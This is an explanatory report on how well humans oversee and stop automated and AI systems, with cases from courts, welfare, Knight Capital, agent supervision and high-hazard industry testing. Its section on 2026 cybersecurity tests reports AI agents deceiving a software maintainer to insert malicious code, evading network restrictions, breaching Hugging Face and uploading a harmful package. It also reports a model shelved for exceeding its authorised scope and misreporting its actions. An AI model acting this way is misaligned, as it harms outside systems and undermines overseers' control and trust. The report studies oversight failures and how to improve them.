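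The first randomised field trial of algorithmic advice to judges took place in another court, where judges saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that the judges followed the advice 70% of the time, but it made no significant difference to their error rates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which describes the trial, found that replacing the judges with the score would have produced worse decisions about cash bail. The two courts used different tools, so neither result shows that judges in general should defer to an algorithm or ignore it.

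Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing algorithm even declined over time. These findings help balance the experiments on automation bias, but judges can do as much harm by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice.

### Where review changed little

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases.

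Other evidence points to weak review, although a rate that low could also mean that the questionnaire worked well. *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (AlgorithmWatch, 2019) reports that clerks lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors and tended to think the computer was objective. The Polish government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

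Figures from Spain are similar, and the stakes are higher. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, and AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in only 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use another system, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) found that officers, who could raise the automatic score but not lower it, kept it in 95% of cases.

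*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (New York Times, 2024) reported on a review of 98 killings of women. The algorithm, VioGén, had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Officers had the power to raise those scores, and human review did not prevent the deaths. But these killings are rare, and a large group of women with low scores will include some victims even if the tool is good and officers are careful. To judge the officers, we would need to know what warning signs they had in each case and how often they saw the same signs in cases that did not end in a killing.

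In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff noticed the errors but couldn't stop them. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations, rather than AI, to claim back welfare payments. The system often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way.

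The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) documented warnings from inside the government. Lawyers in one department had advised in 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the law. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, wrote to the head of her department explaining in detail how the system was getting debts wrong. The scheme continued for more than two years after that. Taylor had the knowledge and the motive to correct the errors, but not the authority. An override rate would not have recorded her objections, because they concerned the method rather than an individual decision.

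### Conditions for useful overrides

These workplaces differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition, but the best-supported condition is access to information that doesn't come from the AI system. Radiologists had the scan itself, and in the system Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, they had nearly always opened it before the program's alert arrived. Call workers had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to use the records before the program existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

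However, more information doesn't help people who can't tell what matters. The bail judges all received reports with details that the algorithm didn't use. Skilled judges gave weight to useful details, such as signs that a defendant might be dangerous. Unskilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing about another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

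Time probably matters too, since reviewers can't use records they have no time to open. Call workers had time to look through the files, while Polish clerks apparently did not. Bail judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. But none of these studies varied only the time available, so they can't show how much time a reviewer needs.

Overseers need the authority to override an algorithm, but authority alone isn't enough. Bail judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and most of them made outcomes worse when they did. In Allegheny County, workers needed permission to reject the highest-risk label but still rejected it in about a third of cases. Workers who need approval can therefore still act on their disagreement, provided that supervisors are willing to give it.

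Few of these overseers learned reliably whether they had been right. A judge may hear that a released defendant was rearrested, but never finds out whether a jailed one would have been harmless. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that this makes the phrase "human in the loop" misleading. In a robot's control loop, sensors report the result of each action, but a person who makes a decision about someone else often doesn't learn the result. Hospitals can supply some of this feedback by re-reading cases. Northwell's researchers recommended a quality oversight process for this kind of program, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*.

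The penalty for disagreeing with a recommendation affects how much evidence people want before they override it. Kentucky bail judges already received risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating the scores stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. A likely reason is that a judge who follows official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

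Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. The share of defendants who broke the rules of their release hardly changed, so agreeing with the algorithm more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

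### The moral crumple zone

An overseer can also be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

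In 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Its only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and had turned off the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. Federal investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but decided not to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

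Vasquez was partly to blame, since an attentive operator might have braked in time. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a mostly reliable car for hours and react within seconds, which people do badly. Uber, unlike Vasquez, could also have added a second operator or a better braking system.

In Albright's Kentucky findings, an official recommendation seems to have taken some of the blame off the judge, whereas in Elish's moral crumple zone, the person takes blame that belongs to the system's designers or managers. Which of these happens depends partly on how the organisation investigates mistakes. Reviewers have a reason to agree with the AI system if the organisation accepts agreement as a good excuse but treats a mistaken override as misconduct. An organisation that blames the reviewer for every bad outcome has less reason to ask whether the system or the workload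 was at fault.

Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who argues in a review of oversight policies that such policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm, because a human officially made the decision. For instance, a welfare office could answer a complaint about its scoring system by naming the clerk who approved the score, even if that clerk had two minutes for the case and no access to the file.

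## Can organisations stop and repair a failing system in time?

As Robodebt showed, noticing a failure limits the harm only if the organisation then stops it. If a faulty system does harm at a steady rate r, the total harm before it stops is

H = r × (n + d + s)

where n is the time people take to notice the fault, d the time they take to decide what to do, and s the time they take to stop the system.

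Suppose a fault in the bank's ranking program wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day. Recruiters take 60 days to see the pattern, managers take four days to agree to suspend the program, and the software company takes a day to switch it off. By then the program has wrongly rejected 1,300 people. An instant off switch would have spared 20 of them, but 600 would have been spared if recruiters had noticed the fault in 30 days. The time taken to decide and stop matters much more for a system that can do ruinous damage in minutes.

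The bank's work doesn't end when the program stops. The table follows the same fault from the first alert to the repair.

| Step | What happens at the bank | What it takes besides a written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A recruiter or a monitoring tool flags odd rankings | A signal that reaches someone who will read it and knows that it matters |
| Triage | Staff judge whether this is one bad ranking or a fault in the program | Access to the logs, and a person who understands the program |
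| Authority to stop | Someone suspends the program in the middle of a hiring round | A person on duty who may act without asking, and whose manager accepts some false alarms |
| Safe state | The program stops ranking, and nobody acts on the rankings it has already produced | A switch that staff have tried, and knowledge of which other systems use the rankings |
| Fallback | Recruiters read the CVs themselves | Enough people who can still do the work |
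| Correction | The bank finds the applicants it wrongly rejected and reconsiders them | Logs that go back far enough, and a post that is still open |
| Report | The bank tells the provider and, where the law requires it, the authorities | Facts that staff can establish within the legal deadline |
| Fix | The provider repairs the program and the bank tests it before using it again | The real cause, and someone who can refuse to restart |

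The order isn't fixed. A bank that insists on finding the cause before it suspends the program lets the harm continue during the investigation.

Turning a system off does not always leave it in a safe state. If the head-CT program stops, radiologists still have an ordinary queue of scans. But a patient whose insulin pump stops may get no insulin, and a trading firm that stops sending orders still owns the shares it has bought.

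Whether an organisation can return to manual work depends on staffing decisions that managers may have made years earlier. If 1,000 people apply each week and a recruiter needs five minutes for each CV, reading them all takes 83 hours, which is more than two weeks' work for one person. A bank that cut its recruitment team to one person after buying a screening program can't keep up with the applications by hand, so its managers have a strong reason to leave a faulty program running.

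Organisations may also be unable to correct a failure because they have deleted the logs. The AI Act lets deployers delete logs after six months, so a bank that discovers a fault eight months after it began may have no way to identify the first people harmed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, bought and sold shares uncontrollably for 45 minutes. The router was conventional automation rather than AI, but the case is useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what staff could see and do at each stage, and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

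A 2010 rule already covered this risk. It required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Brokers also had to document the controls, review their effectiveness every year, and have their chief executive certify that the controls complied with the rule.

Knight's compliance department listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they functioned as intended and concluded that Knight met the rule. But the review didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In the auditors' terms used earlier, Knight checked whether its existing controls operated but not whether they were adequate as a set. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to identify them. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes"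 to comply. The SEC treated this wording as an unintended drafting error, but still as a violation.

In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that activated the old code. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

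Knight received the first warnings on the morning of 1 August, before the error had become expensive. From 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails, each identifying the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so the firm missed the chance to find the fault in the 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large volume of shares building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

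They had no guidance on when to disconnect the router. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old code on those servers started running too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

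Knight had also missed an earlier chance to learn. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, as could a procedure that fed the emails into Knight's monitoring. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreeing to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its response to incidents. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

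According to the SEC, Knight broke a fairly good rule. The rule required controls that might have stopped the router, and a review of whether those controls were effective. Knight's staff largely turned that review into an inventory, and the order shows no sign that anyone outside the firm tested the result before August 2012.

### How many organisations know how fast they could stop?

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 3,400 people in those fields worldwide about AI in their organisations. In the results ISACA (2026) released in March, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. In ISACA's separately reported European results, 59% did not know and 21% expected their organisation to halt a system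 within half an hour.

Policies were more common than tested procedures. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. ISACA's *The AI security gap* found that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, while 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed.

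Responsibility was similarly unclear. When ISACA asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% didn't know. Staff who have to call an executive at night to get a system switched off need to know which executive to call.

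These figures record what people believe, not how long shutdowns took. A privacy specialist may not know how to stop a system that an engineer at the same organisation could stop in a minute, so 56% probably overstates the share of organisations that would be slow. The question also covered every kind of AI system, from writing assistants to software that moves money. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, so it benefits if employers worry about the gap.

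The 32% of respondents who expected to stop a system within an hour may also be too optimistic, and an hour would have been too long for Knight. Even if every respondent with a regularly tested process was in that group, more than 60% of the group had no regular test to support their estimate.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents are harder to oversee because they take many actions in a row, often faster than a person can judge them. If an agent sends 40 permission requests an hour and a careful check of each takes three minutes, the overseer needs two hours to review one hour of the agent's work. The organisation then has to slow the agent down, let the overseer approve most requests without much thought, or let the agent act without approval.

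Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used such agents for their jobs, most of them daily. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete
- planning the task together with the agent and splitting it into small pieces
- watching the agent while it works
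- reviewing the result afterwards

The developers talked most about reviewing results and seldom watched an agent at work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did usually skimmed it. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so some developers preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting is a good response when the agent has only edited a copy of some code, but a poor one if it has already sent emails or made payments.

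Reviewing the agent's work afterwards was also hard. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size first spent quite a bit of time working out the agent's code. After each fix, developers felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed something else. So they took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Passing tests are the weakest evidence when the agent also wrote them, because they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

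Some developers matched their scrutiny to the stakes. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. This is sensible as long as the prototypes don't later become products.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 were regular users, so less experienced people probably oversee agents less well. When interviewed in July and August 2025, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which the researchers suggest is one reason they felt little need to watch. A team that lets an agent run for hours or days loses the protection of keeping tasks small.

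### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a task, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and approve the risky ones. Repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare moment when it fails.

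They also suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training may produce more such summaries, which would make careful review even less likely.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. The interviews with developers support the account of shortcuts and growing distance from the work. The evidence for loss of skill, such as studies of Polish endoscopists and of programmers learning a new library, comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who supervised agents over months or years. The feedback loop is a hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues present as a risk. Researchers could test it, for example by checking whether agents' summaries become more confident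 as their overseers tire.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, but the evidence that people are failing to adapt comes partly from self-reports and early findings, which can't show how overseers will cope after five years of practice.

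Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, and they recommend some tools themselves, such as grouping related changes so that a person can review them together. But they caution that a tired person won't read a better explanation either. An employer has to provide breaks, reasonable workloads and people who know the job, however good the tools are.

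The most ambitious objection is that developers will make agents reliable enough to need no overseer. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this and that organisations need oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' approval can make agents that reliable, because the approval may come from the same worn-out overseers. This second argument is weaker than the first because it doesn't apply to training methods that avoid human ratings.

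Proposed remedies include planting errors for overseers to find, and giving those who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. Staff could also regularly do the job without AI. Whoever approves an agent's work should not gain from approving it. Employers could also limit what an agent may do alone and automate any checks that don't need judgment, which would leave people with fewer and more important decisions.

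The paper doesn't test these remedies together, and it acknowledges drawbacks. Timing how long people spend on each review is workplace surveillance, and staff who know the measure can learn to satisfy it without reviewing more carefully. The remedies also improve an overseer's judgment more than their speed. If an agent can do serious damage in a minute, even a well-rested reviewer who checks its work every hour will be too late to prevent it.

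### Who noticed the agents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access, while OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep theirs offline.

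| Who ran the tests | Earliest known activity | Who noticed, and when | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | An outside programmer rejected an agent's code; AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July | AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI | May | An OpenAI team saw some signs in late May; Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems in mid-July; an OpenAI alert followed on 19 July | Hugging Face contained the intrusion; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
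| Anthropic | April | Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July by reviewing old records | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July |

In the most serious case at AISI, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, recognised the code as malicious and refused it despite the agent's attempts at deception. The maintainer was unusually well placed to stop the agent, because the code would have stayed out of the project even if the maintainer had done nothing, and the maintainer could read the code itself without relying on the agent's description.

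AISI's own staff took longer to notice the activity, which lasted about three days before general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The team then began its review within minutes and isolated the machines within the hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran, and it says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and no real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Because only one alert maintainer was involved, the incident doesn't show how many others would have approved the code.

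At OpenAI, the problem was that warning signs didn't reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. They had the affected service rebuilt and the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways around the restrictions. Staff had repaired the immediate fault without finding the wider problem, as at Knight after its loss in 2011.

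Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face fixed the problem early the following week and disclosed it on 16 July, according to ORX's *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two security teams made contact. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble, and its investigators made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

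OpenAI used automated monitors to read agents' written reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about these agents.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and on who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they are still unsure by then, the test stops, whereas Knight's router kept trading while people looked for the cause. Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent to keep running, and OpenAI eventually aims to have severe cases trigger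 an automatic shutdown.

Anthropic received no alert and began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that uncovered three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic and its testing partner had wrongly believed that the test machines were offline. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations whose systems the models had entered, and neither had noticed. The quickest detection was by a public software library's automated security system, which removed a harmful package about an hour after a model had uploaded it, though 15 systems had already run it.

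Keeping the records made this late discovery possible. It also allowed Anthropic to notify the organisations it had harmed, and AISI to search all 122 runs and begin auditing older tests.

In all three cases, people stopped the tests within about a day of realising that something serious was happening. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody was looking or those who had seen something hadn't told the people in charge. A faster stop button would have changed little, much as in the example of the bank's ranking program.

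These cases may make stopping a failing system look easier than it usually is. The organisations employed security specialists and could cancel a test without letting down any customers. A company that stopped the agents handling its invoices would have to find people to do that work. The evidence also excludes incidents that nobody noticed and comes mostly from the organisations' own accounts, although two independent research groups published their own findings on the OpenAI case (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

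### A model stopped before release

An organisation has the most time to act before anyone depends on a system. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its own actions.

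The decision had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, from an account in the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. Stelling and colleagues had found that companies' published frameworks often left it unclear who could make such a decision, but in this case a bad internal test result reached people with the authority to act on it, and they cancelled a launch that was weeks away.

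OpenAI did not need most of the steps that went wrong at Knight, because it had no users to move to another system, no past decisions to correct and no losses mounting by the minute. This one cancelled launch shows that OpenAI can reject a model, but not how many models with similar faults its tests have let through.

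## How do other high-hazard industries test the people in charge?

Reactor accidents and attempts to carry a bomb onto a plane are too rare to show whether the people guarding against them are good at it. Regulators in nuclear power, airport security, medical devices and finance therefore run or require staged tests, as well as asking for procedures and training records.

| Test | Who or what it tests | What happens | How often | What counts as failure |
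|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator exams (US) | Every licensed operator | A written exam, and plant faults on a simulator | Operating test yearly, written exam in each cycle of up to two years | Failing either part |
| Control-room validation (US) | The design, with a sample of licensed crews | Emergencies in a realistic copy of the control room | Before the regulator accepts a new or changed design | Missing a limit set beforehand |
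| Threat image projection (EU) | Each X-ray screener | The scanner adds a picture of a weapon to a real bag | In 1% to 4% of bags | A hit rate below a threshold |
| Covert airport tests (US) | The whole checkpoint | A tester tries to carry a weapon through | Without warning | The weapon gets through |
| Medical device validation (US) | The device, with at least 15 people from each user group | Tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm | Before approval, and after design changes that affect those tasks | Serious mistakes that a better design could prevent |
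| Trading controls (EU) | The firm's systems and procedures | Stress tests and a self-assessment | Yearly | Any deficiency the firm finds |
| Simulated attacks (EU) | Major banks and other financial firms | Hired hackers attack live systems | Normally at least every three years | No pass mark, but the bank must fix weaknesses |

### Reactor operators

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania didn't realise that a valve had stuck open. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Since 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994), US rules have included training and operating tests on simulators for people who already hold a licence.

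Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator's licence covers only one facility and ends when the operator leaves the job. To keep it, the operator must regularly pass a written exam and an operating test. The simulator normally copies a particular plant's control room, and operators use that plant's procedures.

Nuclear plant operators practise for failures that most of them will never see. Under the standard programme, they practise responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year. Every two years, they also practise for faults such as a broken nuclear instrument or a malfunction in an automatic system that controls the reaction. A plant can use a different programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training before that person returns to duty.

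The rules also deal with fading skills. An operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under a qualified operator's direction before working alone again. The standard programme must also keep operators informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures.

Nuclear plants usually give the requalification tests themselves, so they have a reason to make the tests easy. The NRC can ask for copies or test the operators itself. For licensing exams, its reviewers also assess the quality of the test. In an example in *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), reviewers reject 4 of 15 practical tasks and 3 of 33 simulated events, or 14.6% of all the items.

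The effect of these exams on safety is hard to measure because every US operator takes them, leaving no untested group for comparison. Unplanned reactor shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, but plants also improved their equipment and maintenance over that period.

### Testing a control room with its crew

Good operators can still fail in a badly designed control room. Under NRC guidance, a nuclear plant should therefore test the room, the procedures and the crew together. The participants should be licensed operators with ordinary training. The plant should not use the room's designers, hand-pick its best crews or let participants rehearse the test scenarios.

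The guidance warns against choosing only scenarios that are easy to stage, follow the textbook or are likely to go well. Some scenarios should require the crew to monitor an important automatic system, and others should present a rush of signals after a quiet period. Where possible, the plant should include night shifts and repetitive work that tires people. Some scenarios should also provoke mistakes to see whether the crew recovers.

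In one of the guidance's examples, radioactive water leaks into a normally clean part of the plant where the radiation monitors have failed. Without the monitors, which would give the clearest sign of the leak, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes. It has to work out what is wrong from its understanding of the plant. That task is more like noticing that a credit model has drifted than responding to a fire alarm.

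Before the test, the plant decides what to measure, such as the crew's speed or accuracy, and which results count as a failure. It should allow a margin because performance may vary more in real life than in the test. It has to resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. After a modification, the plant can limit the test to the affected tasks, but it should check whether habits from the old controls cause mistakes with the new ones.

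The nuclear guidance shows that a regulator can ask for a test with typical users without setting one official pass mark for every control room. Article 9 of the AI Act may also call for such a test.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Threat image projection adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system then shows whether it was fake. The system also alerts them when they miss a fake threat. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and means they see threats more often.

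The European Union's (2015) aviation security rules forbid any sign that a false image is coming. They require screeners to pass an image test when they start work, and to pass it again and have their performance at work evaluated at least every three years. Those who don't complete both successfully within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their authorisation. Screeners also need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, unless they get enough practice from false images at work.

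In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Some images are much harder than others, so they wanted to know how many it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones.

While the average hit rate was below 90%, it took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7. This means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. If a set of images has reliability r, a set k times as large has reliability

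kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reaching 0.8 therefore takes about 1.7 times as many images as reaching 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

The scores became less informative over time. By the last six months of the study, it took 189 images to reach 0.7, because most screeners were scoring near the top. They may have become better at detecting threats, or may have seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

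Researchers tested whether the scores predict real performance by comparing them with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get prohibited items past the same screeners. A screener whose hit rate on false images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their hit rate on false images. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

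One reason for the gap may be that some false images look fake. In one, a bomb appears to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that about one image in six had such a flaw. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

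The system also doesn't produce a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners stop many bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid. Without that rate, an airport can't calculate d′, so a rising hit rate may not reflect greater skill.

These studies show that false images can measure skill, but not that they improve it. The evidence for practice away from the checkpoint is better. At two airports, screeners who trained on a computer for about 20 minutes a week became much better at spotting bombs within six months.

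### Covert tests and what happens to the results

A covert test assesses the whole checkpoint, including the scanners, the procedures and the pat-down. In 2015, ABC News reported that US airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officers who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. According to Fortune (2015), the department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for airport screening.

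Roth, the department's inspector general, sent ordinary auditors without special training to eight airports, and the results were consistent at all of them. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015), he told the Senate about failures of technology and procedures as well as human error, so better screeners alone would not have solved the problem.

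In 2017 the failure rate was about 80%, according to a source quoted in International Airport Review. ABC News described this as an improvement and noted that the TSA had opened a training academy after the 2015 tests. The official results are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the screeners improved or the tests became easier.

The American results look far worse than the European study's 79% hit rate, but that figure covers only items hidden in baggage and comes from covert tests the airport organised itself. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that when TSA headquarters and local airport staff tested checkpoints with the same scenarios, the headquarters teams consistently recorded lower detection rates.

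Screeners could often recognise the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, the testers hid every threat in the same bag. A company that tests its own AI overseers could make similar mistakes, such as sending all its test cases on a Friday afternoon.

The TSA was also slow to act on what its better tests found. Headquarters testers had reported nine security weaknesses since 2015 through a new process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none. In some cases the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. GAO (2019) reported in June that the TSA had addressed or was addressing GAO's recommendations, but the new process still hadn't resolved any of the weaknesses.

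In a more recent and worse case, covert tests raised doubts about a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, so the people who could fix the apparent weakness weren't allowed to read about it. Nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, the TSA had not formally responded.

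### Medical devices

When mistakes in using a medical device could cause serious harm, the FDA expects the manufacturer to test whether the intended users can operate the finished product safely. For example, a nurse who misreads a confusing screen on an infusion pump could set it to ten times the intended dose. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends that this test, called human-factors validation, include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients.

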